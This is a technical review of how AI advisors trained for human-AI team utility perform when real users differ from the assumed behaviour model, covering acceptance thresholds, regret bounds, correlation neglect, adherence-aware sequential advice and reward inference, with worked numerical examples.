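# AI Advisors Trained for Team Performance: What Happens When Users Differ from the Assumed Behavior Model

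## How advisors are trained for team performance, and what they assume about users

In AI-advised decision making, a machine-learning model recommends a decision and a person makes it. A hospital may show a physician a patient's predicted risk of death, a lender may show a loan officer an estimate of credit risk, and a court may show a judge the predicted chance that a defendant will offend again. The recommendation's effect depends on how the person responds to it. A correct warning does not help if the physician ignores it, and following a wrong one may lead to a worse decision than the physician would have made without the model.

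Developers usually train these models to be as accurate as possible on their own, which produces an accuracy-trained advisor. They can instead produce a team-trained advisor by training for team utility, which is the value of the final decision that the person and the model reach together, minus a penalty for the person's effort. This approach is appealing because teams of people and AI systems often do worse than the better of the two would alone, as Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) note in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*. But it requires a human behavior model, a formula that predicts how a user will respond to each piece of advice. If real users respond differently, the advisor has been optimized for the wrong behavior.

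### The choice between accepting and solving

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out a simple and complete version of this kind of training. A classifier h receives a case x and returns a probability for each possible decision. The user sees the most probable decision and its probability, called the stated confidence. The user then either accepts this recommendation as the final decision or ignores it and solves the case personally. Solving the case counts as verification in this setup. It takes effort, so it lowers the payoff by λ whatever the outcome. A correct decision adds 1 to the payoff and a wrong one subtracts β, which is at least 1.

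| | Final decision correct | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | 1 | −β |
| Solve | 1 − λ | −β − λ |

When should the user accept? Let p be the stated confidence and a the probability that the user gets a case right when solving it. Accepting has an expected payoff of p − (1 − p)β, which equals (1 + β)p − β. Solving has an expected payoff of (1 + β)a − β − λ. Accepting is at least as good whenever

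p ≥ c, where c = a − λ/(1 + β).

Bansal and colleagues mostly used a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, which puts the threshold c at 0.75. With these values, the user never makes a mistake when solving a case but still accepts a recommendation with up to a one-in-four chance of being wrong, because checking it would use up half the reward for a correct decision.

Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025) derived the same threshold in *When Thinking Pays Off*, with a general reward in place of 1. They see it as a structural cause of overreliance, since even fully informed and rational people will accept advice that is less accurate than their own judgment. Whether this is overreliance depends on whether effort counts. Team utility includes effort, so by that measure overreliance means accepting advice that the person should have checked or rejected, and accepting at 80% confidence in the example above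 is the right choice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines overreliance as accepting incorrect advice, so the same user over-relies whenever the advice turns out to be wrong.

The threshold turns team utility into something a classifier can train on. Write h(x)[y] for the probability that the classifier gives to the true answer y. The expected team utility ψ of a case is then

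- (1 + β) · h(x)[y] − β, if the stated confidence is at least c;
- (1 + β) · a − β − λ, otherwise.

The training loss is −ψ. The lower line of the formula does not contain h, because below the threshold the person does the work. The classifier's predictions there don't affect the score, so training can give up accuracy on those cases to gain it above the threshold. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with clusters of points to be separated by a straight line. The most accurate line classifies every cluster reasonably well but leaves one so close to the boundary that the user must check it. A tilted line misclassifies one small cluster but moves the borderline cluster far enough from the boundary that the user no longer checks it, and the team scores higher.

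The flat part of the loss also makes training hard to start, because a freshly initialized classifier is uncertain about nearly everything and so gets no gradient. Bansal and colleagues therefore started from a classifier already trained for accuracy and retrained it on the new loss.

### Advice and deferral

An advisor differs from a system that routes cases because, in this model, the user decides whether to solve the case. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) used taxonomies from psychology to sort 53 papers on human-AI teams. In these taxonomies, advising means giving professional support without authority over the person advised. They found that the term "human-AI team" covered five distinct types of team, and they doubt that insights carry over freely between them.

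Learning to defer is a different arrangement, in which a model either makes the final prediction or passes the decision to a person. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) trains such a model to account for the person's weaknesses. For example, a model that is unsure about a rare form of melanoma should still predict if the doctor is even worse at recognizing it.

Bansal and colleagues compare their solve option to deferral, but note that the user initiates it, based on a mental model of the AI. A deferral system needs to know how accurate the person is on each kind of case. An advisor needs that information and an acceptance model, which predicts when the user will adopt a recommendation. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) presents an intermediate design, a policy trained to decide whether to show a person supporting information,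 such as a model's prediction, while the person still decides every case. Human behavior also matters in deferral, and *Too Much of the Same* (2026) studies how the selection of cases a deferral system hands over affects the people who receive them.

### What the formula assumes about the person

Bansal and colleagues model a user who is rational, trusts the advisor's stated confidence, is equally accurate on every case and never changes. They state that most of these assumptions are simplifications. The assumptions concern acceptance, verification and rationality, and later work has questioned all three kinds.

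The formula assumes that users take a stated 80% to mean 80%, always accept a recommendation above the threshold and never below it, and don't change this behavior over time. Amin and colleagues replaced the sharp rule with a probability. In their model, people follow their own judgment when they feel confident. Otherwise they accept the recommendation with probability r, the rate at which the AI agrees with them on the cases where they do feel confident. This complicates training because retraining the AI can change how often users accept its advice. Li, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Decoding AI's Nudge*, went further and allowed advice to push a sceptical person away from the recommended answer. Fitted to people's decisions in a diabetes prediction task, their model predicted those decisions better than the alternatives they tried.

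Holstein and colleagues had 180 people label distorted photographs under a time limit, with a classifier's suggestion and its confidence on the screen. Participants who worked under ordinary payment accepted 73% of the suggestions on images where the classifier did better than people, and 22% where people did better. They tended to accept suggestions where the classifier was stronger, though far from perfectly. The experimenters chose the images by who tended to be right, not by stated confidence, so these rates don't directly test a confidence threshold.

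In the formula, verification means that a user who does not accept the recommendation sets it aside, is right with the same probability a on every case, and spends the same effort λ each time. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance* (2024), object to the uniform accuracy and train their own advisors with more weight on cases where people lack confidence. In *The Value of AI Advice* (2024), Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang have experts judge every case before seeing any advice. The experts have therefore already spent the effort of solving the case, and the extra effort comes from reconciling advice that contradicts their first judgment. Wolczynski and colleagues also let acceptance and skill differ from one expert to the next. Holstein and colleagues note that effort and accuracy are difficult to observe and vary across people and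 tasks.

The formula assumes a rational user, who knows a, β and λ and always chooses the option with the higher expected payoff. Amin and colleagues call this a strong assumption. A common way to relax it is quantal response, also called Boltzmann rationality, in which people choose better options more often but not always, and one parameter sets how reliably they choose the better option.

The groups overlap somewhat. A person who overrates their own skill will solve too many cases themselves, and an observer who sees only the choices cannot easily tell whether the person miscalculated or distrusts the AI.

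### Results on six datasets

Bansal and colleagues tested their loss on two synthetic datasets (Scenario1 and Moons) and four real ones covering German credit applications, FICO credit risk, criminal recidivism, and deaths in hospital from the MIMIC-3 records. On each, they trained a linear classifier (logistic regression) and a small neural network, once with log-loss, the standard loss for accurate probabilities, and once with expected team utility. They simulated the user with the formula instead of recruiting people, setting a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1, so a user who solved every case alone would earn 0.5 per case.

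They scored the advisors in two ways. Expected utility, ψ, depends on how much probability the classifier gave to the right answer. Empirical utility is the payoff from the table above for the observed outcome, so an accepted correct recommendation scores 1 whether the stated confidence was 76% or 99%. The table below lists the change from the accuracy-trained to the team-trained advisor, averaged over 50 random splits of the data.

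| Dataset | Model | Accuracy with log-loss | Change in accuracy | Change in expected utility | Change in empirical utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FICO | Linear | 0.729 | −0.247 | +0.013 | −0.075 |
| German credit | Linear | 0.754 | −0.015 | 0 | −0.019 |
| MIMIC | Linear | 0.881 | −0.004 | +0.066 | −0.035 |
| Moons | Linear | 0.885 | −0.020 | +0.079 | −0.006 |
| Recidivism | Linear | 0.669 | −0.170 | +0.015 | −0.020 |
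| Scenario1 | Linear | 0.858 | −0.165 | +0.102 | +0.061 |
| FICO | Network | 0.725 | −0.244 | +0.028 | −0.074 |
| German credit | Network | 0.752 | −0.036 | −0.027 | −0.056 |
| MIMIC | Network | 0.881 | −0.001 | +0.049 | −0.029 |
| Moons | Network | 1.000 | 0 | +0.049 | +0.006 |
| Recidivism | Network | 0.674 | −0.168 | +0.033 | −0.021 |
| Scenario1 | Network | 1.000 | −0.100 | +0.080 | +0.057 |

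Expected utility rose in ten of the twelve comparisons, and empirical utility fell in nine. All three empirical gains came from synthetic data.

Four of the ten gains in expected utility, those on FICO and recidivism, arose because training made the classifier uncertain about every case. The user then solved every case, and the team scored 0.500, the same as the person alone. Bansal and colleagues take this as a sign that an AI advisor may not be worth deploying in such domains, because the accuracy-trained advisor had an expected utility of only 0.487 on FICO. However, its empirical utility was 0.575, so it was improving actual outcomes, and team training removed that benefit.

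Bansal and colleagues tested whether poor optimization explained the mismatch. They reduced each dataset to two features and searched exhaustively for the best linear classifier, a method that cannot get stuck in a local optimum. Expected utility now rose on all six datasets, but empirical utility still fell on five. They conclude that the loss itself conflicts with the outcome measure.

Part of the conflict follows from the formula. Take β = 1 and a recommendation above the threshold, with stated confidence h and a true chance p of being right. Its average score under ψ is (2p − 1)(2h − 1). If the confidence is honest, with p = h = 0.8 for example, the score is 0.36, which is less than the 0.5 for leaving the case to the user. Yet a user who accepts such recommendations earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Training can raise the score by lowering the stated confidence until the user solves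 the case, or by overstating the confidence, since stating 100% would raise the score to 0.6. Bansal and colleagues prefer expected utility partly because they see it as rewarding calibrated confidence. In this range it rewards miscalibrated confidence, even though their assumed user relies on honest confidence.

### How little room there is for error

The gains are small next to the other quantities in the model. The improvement of 0.066 on the hospital data is worth about as much as the effort saved by not solving one case in eight, so even a modest error in the assumptions about the user could outweigh it.

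The kind of error matters, though. Bansal and colleagues propose one correction, which is to let the user accept with some probability below 1 when the advisor's confidence is above the threshold, estimating that probability from past behavior where such data exist. Suppose this probability is q for every such case and the user solves the remaining cases alone. The team's result becomes 0.5 + q(U − 0.5), where U is the result with the original user and 0.5 is the person's result alone. Every advisor's margin over the person alone shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of advisors doesn't change. Occasional refusals at a uniform rate therefore make team training less valuable but not harmful.

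Users who accept advice below the threshold can do worse with the team-trained advisor, because that is where it has given up accuracy. With β = 1, a user who accepts everything earns twice the advisor's accuracy minus one. On FICO, this user earns 0.458 per case with the accuracy-trained linear advisor and −0.036 with the team-trained one. On Scenario1, where team training did best on actual outcomes, the figures are 0.716 and 0.386. The team-trained advisor gains 0.061 there with the assumed user and loses 0.330 with the user who accepts everything, so it does worse on average once about 16% of users accept everything. The loss is smaller on the hospital data, where the two linear advisors differ by only 0.004 in accuracy.

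Wrong assumptions about skill and stakes also matter, because the gain from team training depends on both. On FICO the expected gain was 0.013 for a person who is always right when solving the task themselves, 0.071 for one who is right 90% of the time, and 0.133 at 80%. On the hospital data the gain was 0.066 when the penalty for a mistake equaled the reward for a correct decision, 0.008 when the penalty was three times the reward, and zero at five times.

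Bansal and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits. They expect users to form mental models richer than a single threshold, as drivers do when they learn to override a car's autopilot in sun glare or on certain roads. They expect those models to change with experience and differ between people, and many users to combine the AI's evidence with their own instead of choosing one or the other. They warn that underestimating costs can still lead to serious mistakes, and that a policy of trusting every confident recommendation "can be dangerous" in real settings. They call studies with human participants an important next step.

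### Misspecification and regret

An advisor's assumed model of human behavior is misspecified when real users behave differently. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics for Decision Making*, describes the common practice of "as-if optimization", in which an analyst estimates a model and then makes the decision that would be best if the estimate were accurate. Team training does this with a model that includes the user's behavior. Manski argues for judging such decisions across every state of the world that one considers possible, not only those the model allows.

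To judge it in Manski's way, write V(A, u) for the team utility that advisor A achieves with user u. Three advisors then need comparing for any real user: the accuracy-trained advisor, the team-trained advisor, which maximizes V for the assumed user, and the best advisor for the user actually present. The regret of an advisor is the shortfall against that best one:

regret(A, u) = max over A′ of V(A′, u) − V(A, u).

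Giacchetta and colleagues define regret similarly. They measure how far a disclosure policy built on estimated human error rates falls short of the policy built on the true rates, and they prove an upper bound on this shortfall that grows with the estimation error. A team-trained advisor has zero regret if the real user matches the assumed one and the optimizer finds the best solution. The optimizer fails to do so for the neural network on German credit data. An accuracy-trained advisor generally has some regret with every user. Team training is the better choice as long as its regret with real users is lower than that, and robust objectives are designed to keep regret tolerable across a range of users.

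As a rough calculation from the FICO results, suppose developers train an advisor for a person who never errs when solving, then give it to someone who is right on 80% of cases. The advisor is uncertain about everything, so this person solves every case and gets an expected utility of 2 × 0.8 − 1 − 0.5 = 0.1. This user's threshold for accepting a recommendation falls to 0.55, so they might accept a few near-random recommendations, but these would hardly help. An advisor trained for this person's real skill reaches 0.390, and the accuracy-trained advisor reaches 0.257. The regret is 0.29 for the advisor trained for a perfect solver and 0.133 for the accuracy-trained one. Overestimating the user's accuracy by 20 percentage points therefore more than doubles the loss that team training was meant to remove.

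## What theory says a wrong user model costs

Some errors in a user model barely reduce team performance, while others reduce it by more than team training improves it. Two hypothetical advisors illustrate the difference. Both examples use the values that Bansal and colleagues mostly used, a = 1, λ = 0.5 and β = 1. With these values, the user accepts any recommendation with a stated confidence of at least 75%, and solving a case personally is worth 0.5.

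Advisor S is right on 85% of every kind of case and always states 85% confidence. The user accepts all its advice, and the team earns 2 × 0.85 − 1 = 0.70 per case. Advisor T is right on 98% of cases in one half and 60% in the other, and its stated confidence matches its accuracy in each half. The user accepts its advice on the first half, which is worth 0.96 per case, and solves the other half themselves, so the team earns 0.73 per case on average. T is less accurate than S overall, at 79%, but training for team utility would select T.

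### Which errors reverse the choice

The table changes one assumption about the user at a time.

| Real user | Team utility with S | Team utility with T |
|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Ignores 40% of high-confidence advice | 0.62 | 0.638 |
| Accepts 40% of low-confidence advice unchecked | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| Accepts all advice | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Is right on only 95% of the cases they solve | 0.70 | 0.68 |
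| Spends effort 0.6 on each case they solve | 0.70 | 0.68 |

T never does worse than S when users ignore confident advice. If users solve a share r of the cases with confident advice themselves, S earns 0.70 − 0.20r and T earns 0.73 − 0.23r. T's lead is 0.03 − 0.03r, which reaches zero only when users ignore all advice and are effectively working alone in both teams.

The choice between T and S does reverse if users accept low-confidence advice often enough. Each time they do, a case they would have solved, worth 0.5, becomes a guess worth 2 × 0.6 − 1 = 0.2. Low-confidence cases are half of the total, so if users accept the advice unchecked in a share q of them, T earns 0.73 − 0.15q. S gives no low-confidence advice and stays at 0.70, so T falls behind once q exceeds 0.2.

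T's lead also depends on how accurately people solve cases. If users who check are right with probability a′, the lead is a′ − 0.97 for a′ above 0.85, so an error rate above 3% makes T the worse choice. Below 0.85, users who know their own skill would rather accept a recommendation that is 60% likely to be right than solve the case, and T trails by 0.12. The lead also changes if the effort of checking is misjudged. It grows to 0.08 if the penalty for checking is 0.4 and disappears if the penalty is 0.56.

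The asymmetry arises because S relies on the user only to accept good advice, while T also relies on the user to notice its low confidence on half of the cases and then solve them well. Distrust of confident advice hurts both advisors about equally, but careless acceptance and poor solving hurt only T. Among users who solve perfectly at the assumed effort, T gains at most 0.03 over S and can lose 0.12. The robust objectives discussed later address how to choose between the two when q is uncertain.

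### A bound on the regret

The same reasoning gives a limit on regret for any set of advisors. Let u₀ be the assumed user, u the real one, A₀ the advisor that is best for u₀, and A* the advisor that is best for u. The regret of A₀ splits into three differences:

V(A*, u) − V(A₀, u) = [V(A*, u) − V(A*, u₀)] + [V(A*, u₀) − V(A₀, u₀)] + [V(A₀, u₀) − V(A₀, u)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because A₀ is the best advisor for the assumed user. Each outer bracket compares the utility of a single advisor under the two users. If ε is the largest such gap over all advisors, then

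regret ≤ 2ε.

The bound is often loose, as rearranging the equation shows. Let D(A) = V(A, u₀) − V(A, u) be the amount by which the developer overestimates advisor A. Then the regret equals D(A₀) − D(A*), minus the lead that A₀ had over A* with the assumed user. For users who accept everything, D is 0.15 for T and zero for S, and T's lead was 0.03, so the regret is 0.12 against a bound of 0.30. For users who ignore all advice, D is 0.23 for T and 0.20 for S. The difference of 0.03 equals T's lead, so the regret is zero against a bound of 0.46.

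A user model that predicts behavior badly can still lead to the right choice of advisor if it is wrong by similar amounts for all the candidates. The choice can be wrong even when the model predicts behavior well in most situations, if its few errors fall on the cases where the candidates differ.

### Why small errors sometimes cost very little

If the developer can adjust the advisor continuously and team utility varies smoothly with the adjustment, the utility curve is flat at the best setting, so a slightly different setting loses very little utility. When a small error in the user model shifts the chosen setting in proportion, the regret grows with the square of the error.

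For example, a person might make a numerical forecast m, see advice, and move a fraction w of the way toward it. To bring the final forecast to a target r, the advisor should recommend m + (r − m)/w, which overshoots r because the person moves only part of the way. An advisor built for the wrong fraction w₀ brings the person w/w₀ of the way to the target, leaving a squared error of (1 − w/w₀)²(r − m)². If the developer assumes a fraction of 0.5, this error is 1% of (r − m)² when the real fraction is 0.45 and 4% when it is 0.40.

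This reasoning fails for a choice between a few fixed advisors. With only S and T available, small errors cause no loss, because the regret of choosing T is zero until q reaches 0.2. Beyond that, regret rises linearly as 0.15(q − 0.2).

Sharp acceptance thresholds can make regret jump. Suppose training raises the advisor's confidence from 70% to 80% on 40% of cases, but causes mistakes elsewhere that reduce the payoff by 0.02 per case on average. If the user accepts at 75%, as assumed, the change gains 0.4 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 0.04, which outweighs the loss. The result is the same for a user who accepts only at 80% or above. A user who requires at least 81% still solves all of those cases alone, so the gain disappears and the 0.02 loss remains. A quantal response model, in which acceptance becomes gradually more likely as confidence rises, smooths out these jumps but does not remove the kink that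 comes from having few advisors to choose from.

### Users who also consult a personal AI

*Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) studies the forecasting setup with a second source of advice that the advisor does not control. For example, an employee might receive a recommendation from a company's system and then ask a personal assistant such as ChatGPT for another opinion. The advisor can predict the assistant's recommendation by querying the same tool, but it knows only the probability p that the user will consult the assistant.

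Let D be the forecast the user would reach without the assistant, s the assistant's recommendation, and t the assistant's influence relative to the combined influence of the advisor and the user's own estimate. A user who consults the assistant reaches the forecast (D + ts)/(1 + t). The advisor can set D through its own recommendation, but it has to do so before observing whether the user consults the assistant.

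Suppose the target is 100, the assistant recommends 90, and t = 1. If users always consult the assistant, the advisor can steer them to D = 110, and averaging with 90 gives exactly 100. If they consult it with probability 2/3, the best choice is D = 103.3. The forecast then ends 3.3 too high without the assistant and 3.3 too low with it, for a mean squared error of 11.1. An advisor whose user model leaves out the assistant steers users to 100, and those who consult the assistant end at 95. The mean squared error is then 16.7, so the regret is 5.6. The remaining 11.1 is not regret, because no single recommendation is right both with and without the assistant.

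Liu and Sinchaisri prove that this unavoidable loss is zero when consultation never or always happens, and that it peaks in between, at p = (1 + t)/(2 + t). It also increases with t. Any other recommendation adds a loss proportional to the square of its distance from the best one, so a moderate error in p matters little. In the example, an advisor that assumes p = 1/2 has a mean squared error of 12.0, a regret of only 0.9. If the advisor can only partly predict the assistant, it should counteract the predictable part, and the unpredictable part adds a further loss.

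They also ran an online forecasting game in which 69 participants saw numerical advice labeled as coming from an enterprise AI or a personal one. When shown both recommendations, participants gave their own first judgment about a third of the weight. A simple counteracting policy assumed that they would ignore that judgment and weight the two recommendations equally. It reduced the average forecast error compared with unadjusted advice, but did not eliminate it.

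One objection to this kind of advice is that the advisor recommends a number other than its own best estimate to cancel an expected influence, and the calculation works only while the user takes that number at face value. Liu and Sinchaisri assume that the user does not try to decode the recommendation. If users discovered the practice and trusted the advisor less, t would rise, and so would the loss.

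### The value of information and the penalty for misuse

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, separate what an AI could contribute from what people do with it. This is a different group from Amin, Yin and Khanna, whose acceptance model appeared earlier. Let H be what the person knows and A the AI's signal. The marginal value of the AI, v(A | H), is the reduction in expected loss for a person who combines both sources perfectly. For squared error, log loss and other losses in the same family, known as Bregman losses, they prove that

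loss of the person alone − loss of the person with the AI = v(A | H) − penalty.

The penalty is the expected loss when the person's actual decision is scored as if the perfect decision were the truth. Assistance makes people's decisions worse whenever the penalty exceeds the marginal value. A developer who assumes that users combine information perfectly counts the marginal value but leaves out the penalty.

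Their main example is correlation neglect, in which a person treats the AI's recommendation as independent evidence although it partly rests on facts the person already has. A physician who sees a worrying test result, and then an AI warning based on the same result, may count it twice. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues model this with normally distributed signals. The person's prior belief, own signal and AI signal have precisions τ₀, τ_H and τ_A, where higher precision means less noise. The overlap ρ is the share of the AI's information that the person already has. The expected squared error of the assisted person is

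1/T + 2ρτ_A/T², with T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

The person alone has an error of 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). If the overlap ρ is below one half, the AI always helps. Above one half, it helps only if its precision exceeds (τ₀ + τ_H)(2ρ − 1), so a weak AI with mostly redundant information increases the person's error.

Their formulas also show how the wrong user model can lead to choosing the wrong advisor. For example, a person whose error alone is 0.5 (τ₀ = τ_H = 1) could be paired with either of two advisors. One is weak (τ_A = 0.5), but most of its information is new to the person (ρ = 0.2). The other is much stronger (τ_A = 1.35), but it mostly repeats what the person knows (ρ = 0.7).

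| | Weak, little overlap | Strong, much overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Error of the AI alone | 0.667 | 0.426 |
| Value to a perfect user | 0.070 | 0.076 |
| Penalty with correlation neglect | 0.002 | 0.043 |
| Realized gain | 0.068 | 0.033 |

A developer who assumes perfect users or looks only at accuracy would choose the strong advisor. But real users who neglect the correlation gain twice as much from the weak one. The error differs greatly between the two advisors, which is the condition for high regret.

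The strong advisor also does better alone (0.426) than with the person (0.467). Amin, Bennouna and colleagues find a range of overlap and capability in which a person assisted by AI does better than either the person or the AI alone. They conclude that automation eventually outperforms assistance as AI improves, which holds for a user who never learns. They note that training or better interfaces could reduce correlation neglect and extend the range in which assistance is best, and recommend training AI to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

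### Decisions in sequence

When decisions are independent, rare departures from the user model can do only limited harm. Payoffs in the S and T example lie between −1.5 and 1. If the real user departs from the model on a share d of cases, whichever advisor is in use, the predicted utility of each advisor is off by at most 2.5d. This bound does not apply to a sequence of decisions, because one departure can change every later situation.

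Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2026), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, study a person who may not always follow an algorithm's recommendations. They cite a field experiment by Kesavan and Kushwaha in which merchants overrode a data-driven tool 71% of the time, which reduced profitability by 5.77%. The paper's model is a Markov decision process. In each state, an action brings a reward and moves the system to a new state with known probabilities, and future rewards are discounted by a factor γ per period. The person has a habitual policy, which gives an action for each state, and the algorithm recommends another policy. Each period, the person follows the recommendation with probability θ, the adherence level, and otherwise acts from habit. Standard methods choose the recommendations that would be best if the person always followed them (θ = 1). The adherence-aware version chooses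 those that give the best result from the mixture of advice and habit.

A five-state example shows the danger. The person starts in state 1 and habitually moves to state 3 and then to state 4, which gives a reward of 1 in every later period. Going through state 2 instead of state 3 adds a reward of 0.1 on the way, so the standard method recommends moving from 1 to 2 and then to 4. But in state 2, which they normally never visit, the person habitually moves to state 5, which gives a reward of −1 in every later period. Someone who follows the advice into state 2 and then falls back on habit is trapped in state 5. State 2 might be a new treatment that a physician is not used to prescribing.

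Compared with habit alone, the advice changes the expected return by

2θ · γ²/(1 − γ) · (θ − θ̃), where θ̃ = 1 − 0.1(1 − γ)/(2γ).

With γ = 0.5, the advice helps only if the person follows it more than 95% of the time. The person's habit alone yields a return of 0.50, compared with 0.55 if they always follow the advice and 0.455 if they follow it 90% of the time. Longer horizons require closer adherence. With γ = 0.99, habit alone yields 98.01. Always following the advice adds 0.099 to that, while following it 99% of the time reduces it by 1.84.

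Grand-Clément and Pauphilet generalize this result. For any adherence level strictly between 0 and 1, and any amount M, there is a problem in which the standard advice leaves the person at least M worse off than no advice. The proof uses the example above and moves γ toward 1, so the loss accumulates over an ever longer future and becomes arbitrarily large. The loss is more modest as a share of the return. The loss of 1.84 is about 2% of the return from habit. But if state 5 had a reward of −100 per period instead of −1, 99% adherence would wipe out almost the whole return.

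The 2ε bound still holds in these problems, but it guarantees little, because ε can be very large even when the real user almost always behaves as assumed.

#### The best advice for imperfect followers

Finding better advice is no harder than solving the standard problem. Let Q(s, a) be the reward from taking action a in state s plus the discounted value of what follows. The value of a state under the best advice is

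v(s) = max over a of [θ · Q(s, a) + (1 − θ) · Q(s, habit)].

This is an ordinary Markov decision process with altered rewards and transitions, so standard algorithms solve it. The solution needs only one fixed recommendation per state. In the five-state example, it recommends the route through state 2 if θ exceeds θ̃ and otherwise recommends the habit.

Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove several properties of this advice. It never does worse than habit alone, and its return never falls as adherence rises. The advice changes in steps as adherence changes, and the advice that is best for perfect followers stays best until adherence falls below some threshold less than 1. Recommending the habit is optimal in states where the habit already achieves the best possible value. If decisions are independent, as with patients who arrive separately, the best advice does not depend on adherence. This agrees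 with the earlier finding that occasional refusals at a uniform rate shrink every advisor's benefit without changing how the advisors rank.

They also measured the loss from ignoring adherence in two small simulated problems from earlier research. One is deciding when to repair a machine that wears out, and the other is choosing a drug dose for a patient whose health has five possible levels.

| Problem | Person's habit | Largest loss from standard advice | Loss at higher adherence |
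|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Never repair | 13.34% | None from 88% adherence |
| Machine | Repair only when broken or already in long repair | 4.01% | At most 0.5% from 35% |
| Patient | Always low dose | 6.52% | None from 82% |
| Patient | Always medium dose | 0.97% | None from 51% |
| Patient | Always high dose | Close to 0% | None from 20% |

A person's habits matter as much as how often they follow advice. Someone with tolerable habits can ignore a lot of advice without much harm, but someone who habitually waits until the machine breaks needs advice that accounts for this. The percentages come from stylized problems with at most ten states, so they illustrate the mechanism and are not estimates for real clinics or factories.

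#### An unknown adherence level

A developer rarely knows θ exactly. If θ lies between a lower and an upper limit, the developer can choose the advice with the best worst-case result over that range. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet prove that this is the best advice for the lower limit. The developer therefore needs only a level of adherence that it is safe to assume users will reach, rather than an accurate estimate.

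Worst-case advice can be too cautious. In the five-state example with γ = 0.5 and a lower limit of 90%, the worst-case advice is to keep the habit. If people follow every recommendation, this advice gives up 0.05, slightly more than the 0.045 that the standard advice would lose at 90%. With γ = 0.99 and a lower limit of 99%, the worst-case advice gives up at most 0.099 and avoids a loss of 1.84.

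Although the model describes adherence with a single number, θ, it also covers more varied behavior. The best advice stays the same even if the person chooses when to follow it in the most harmful way possible, as long as the probability of following never drops below θ. Adherence can differ between states, and the developer can be uncertain about the person's habits, as long as the uncertainty about one state is separate from the uncertainty about the others. However, if the person will change their habits in only a limited number of states and picks those states adversarially, even approximating the value of a given piece of advice becomes computationally hard.

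### Learning the wrong goals from behavior

In the cases so far, the developer knows what counts as a good result. Often the developer has to infer this too, for instance by estimating from people's choices how much they mind errors and effort. This inference needs a user model, usually quantal response, and if that model is wrong, the developer may train the advisor toward the wrong goal.

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) ask how large that second error can be. They study an algorithm that finds the reward parameters that make a person's observed actions most likely under the assumed model. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

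The negative result applies to problems with continuous actions, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any assumed model, dataset and tolerance, there is a possible person whose behavior stays within that tolerance of the model in every situation, yet whose inferred reward parameters are badly wrong, with a squared error of more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate parameters. The proof constructs a person who differs from the model only at the exact actions in the dataset. In one illustration, the person strongly overvalues a tiny interval around the observed action, but only if their true reward parameter is close to zero. Observing that action is therefore strong evidence for a parameter near zero, but the assumed model doesn't account for this.

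The good news needs an assumption that rules out such spikes, which is that the logarithm of each choice probability is a strongly concave function of the reward parameters. Roughly, if raising the reward for chocolate makes someone less likely to choose vanilla, raising it further must not make vanilla more likely again. Under this condition, with c measuring the strength of the concavity,

expected squared error of the inferred parameters ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the real behavior and the model.

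The bound is linear in the divergence. For small differences, the divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in choice probabilities, so the parameter error grows at most roughly in proportion to the change in behavior. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two biases, a false belief about how actions work and too much weight on near-term rewards. Both bounds are linear in the size of the bias, but their constants become very large when people plan far ahead. For a false belief, the constant contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99.

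Their simulations support the optimistic result. In small grid worlds and in Lunar Lander, a spacecraft-landing game, modest biases led to modest errors in the inferred reward. They then collected games from 10 people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. They trained a policy to imitate these people and gave the algorithm user models that ranged from near-optimal play to the imitated play. The inferred reward improved steadily as the user model came closer to the imitation policy. However, the test treated this policy as the players' true behavior, and because it was fitted to all 10 people together, it leaves out differences between them.

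Hong and colleagues measure error in the reward parameters, so their results do not translate directly into regret. They point out that in some environments a small error in the reward causes a large loss of performance. They also assume that the data would identify the true reward if the user model were right. They give a simple navigation problem in which the concavity condition fails, and warn that relying on the bound in such cases could produce catastrophically bad inferences without anyone noticing.

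### When training the advisor changes the user

All of these results assume that the real user's behavior stays the same when the advisor changes. In practice, people adjust to the advisor they have. The developer fits the user model to data collected with an old advisor, then uses it to train a new one. Users respond differently to the new advisor, so a model that was accurate when fitted becomes inaccurate because training changed the advisor.

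The S and T example shows how this can happen without any mistake in the data. Suppose users have worked with S for a year and have rightly accepted nearly all of its advice. The choice between S and T depends on q, the share of low-confidence advice that users accept unchecked. S never gave low-confidence advice, so the records contain no information about q. If users have learned to click "accept" without reading the confidence and keep doing so with T, T will earn 0.58 instead of the predicted 0.73.

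The regret bound still applies if V(A, u) becomes V(A, u(A)), the utility of advisor A when users behave as they would after working with A. But ε now also covers error on advisors that nobody has used yet. The user model is least reliable for advisors unlike the old one, and optimization favors those advisors if the model overestimates their utility.

Some acceptance models include this dependence. In Amin, Yin and Khanna's model, acceptance depends on how often the AI agrees with confident users. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues cite 2019 work by Bansal and colleagues, which found that an update can make an AI more accurate but the team worse, because people come to rely on the AI too much.

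In *When not to help* (2025), the probability that a person follows advice changes each time the advisor speaks up. It falls if the person would have been right anyway, and rises if the advice prevented a mistake or if the person ignored it and then made one. The best policy therefore sometimes stays silent to preserve the person's attention for the cases that matter. By contrast, training that assumes a fixed adherence level would not penalize an advisor for speaking every time. The model makes the strong assumption that people can tell what they would have decided without help.

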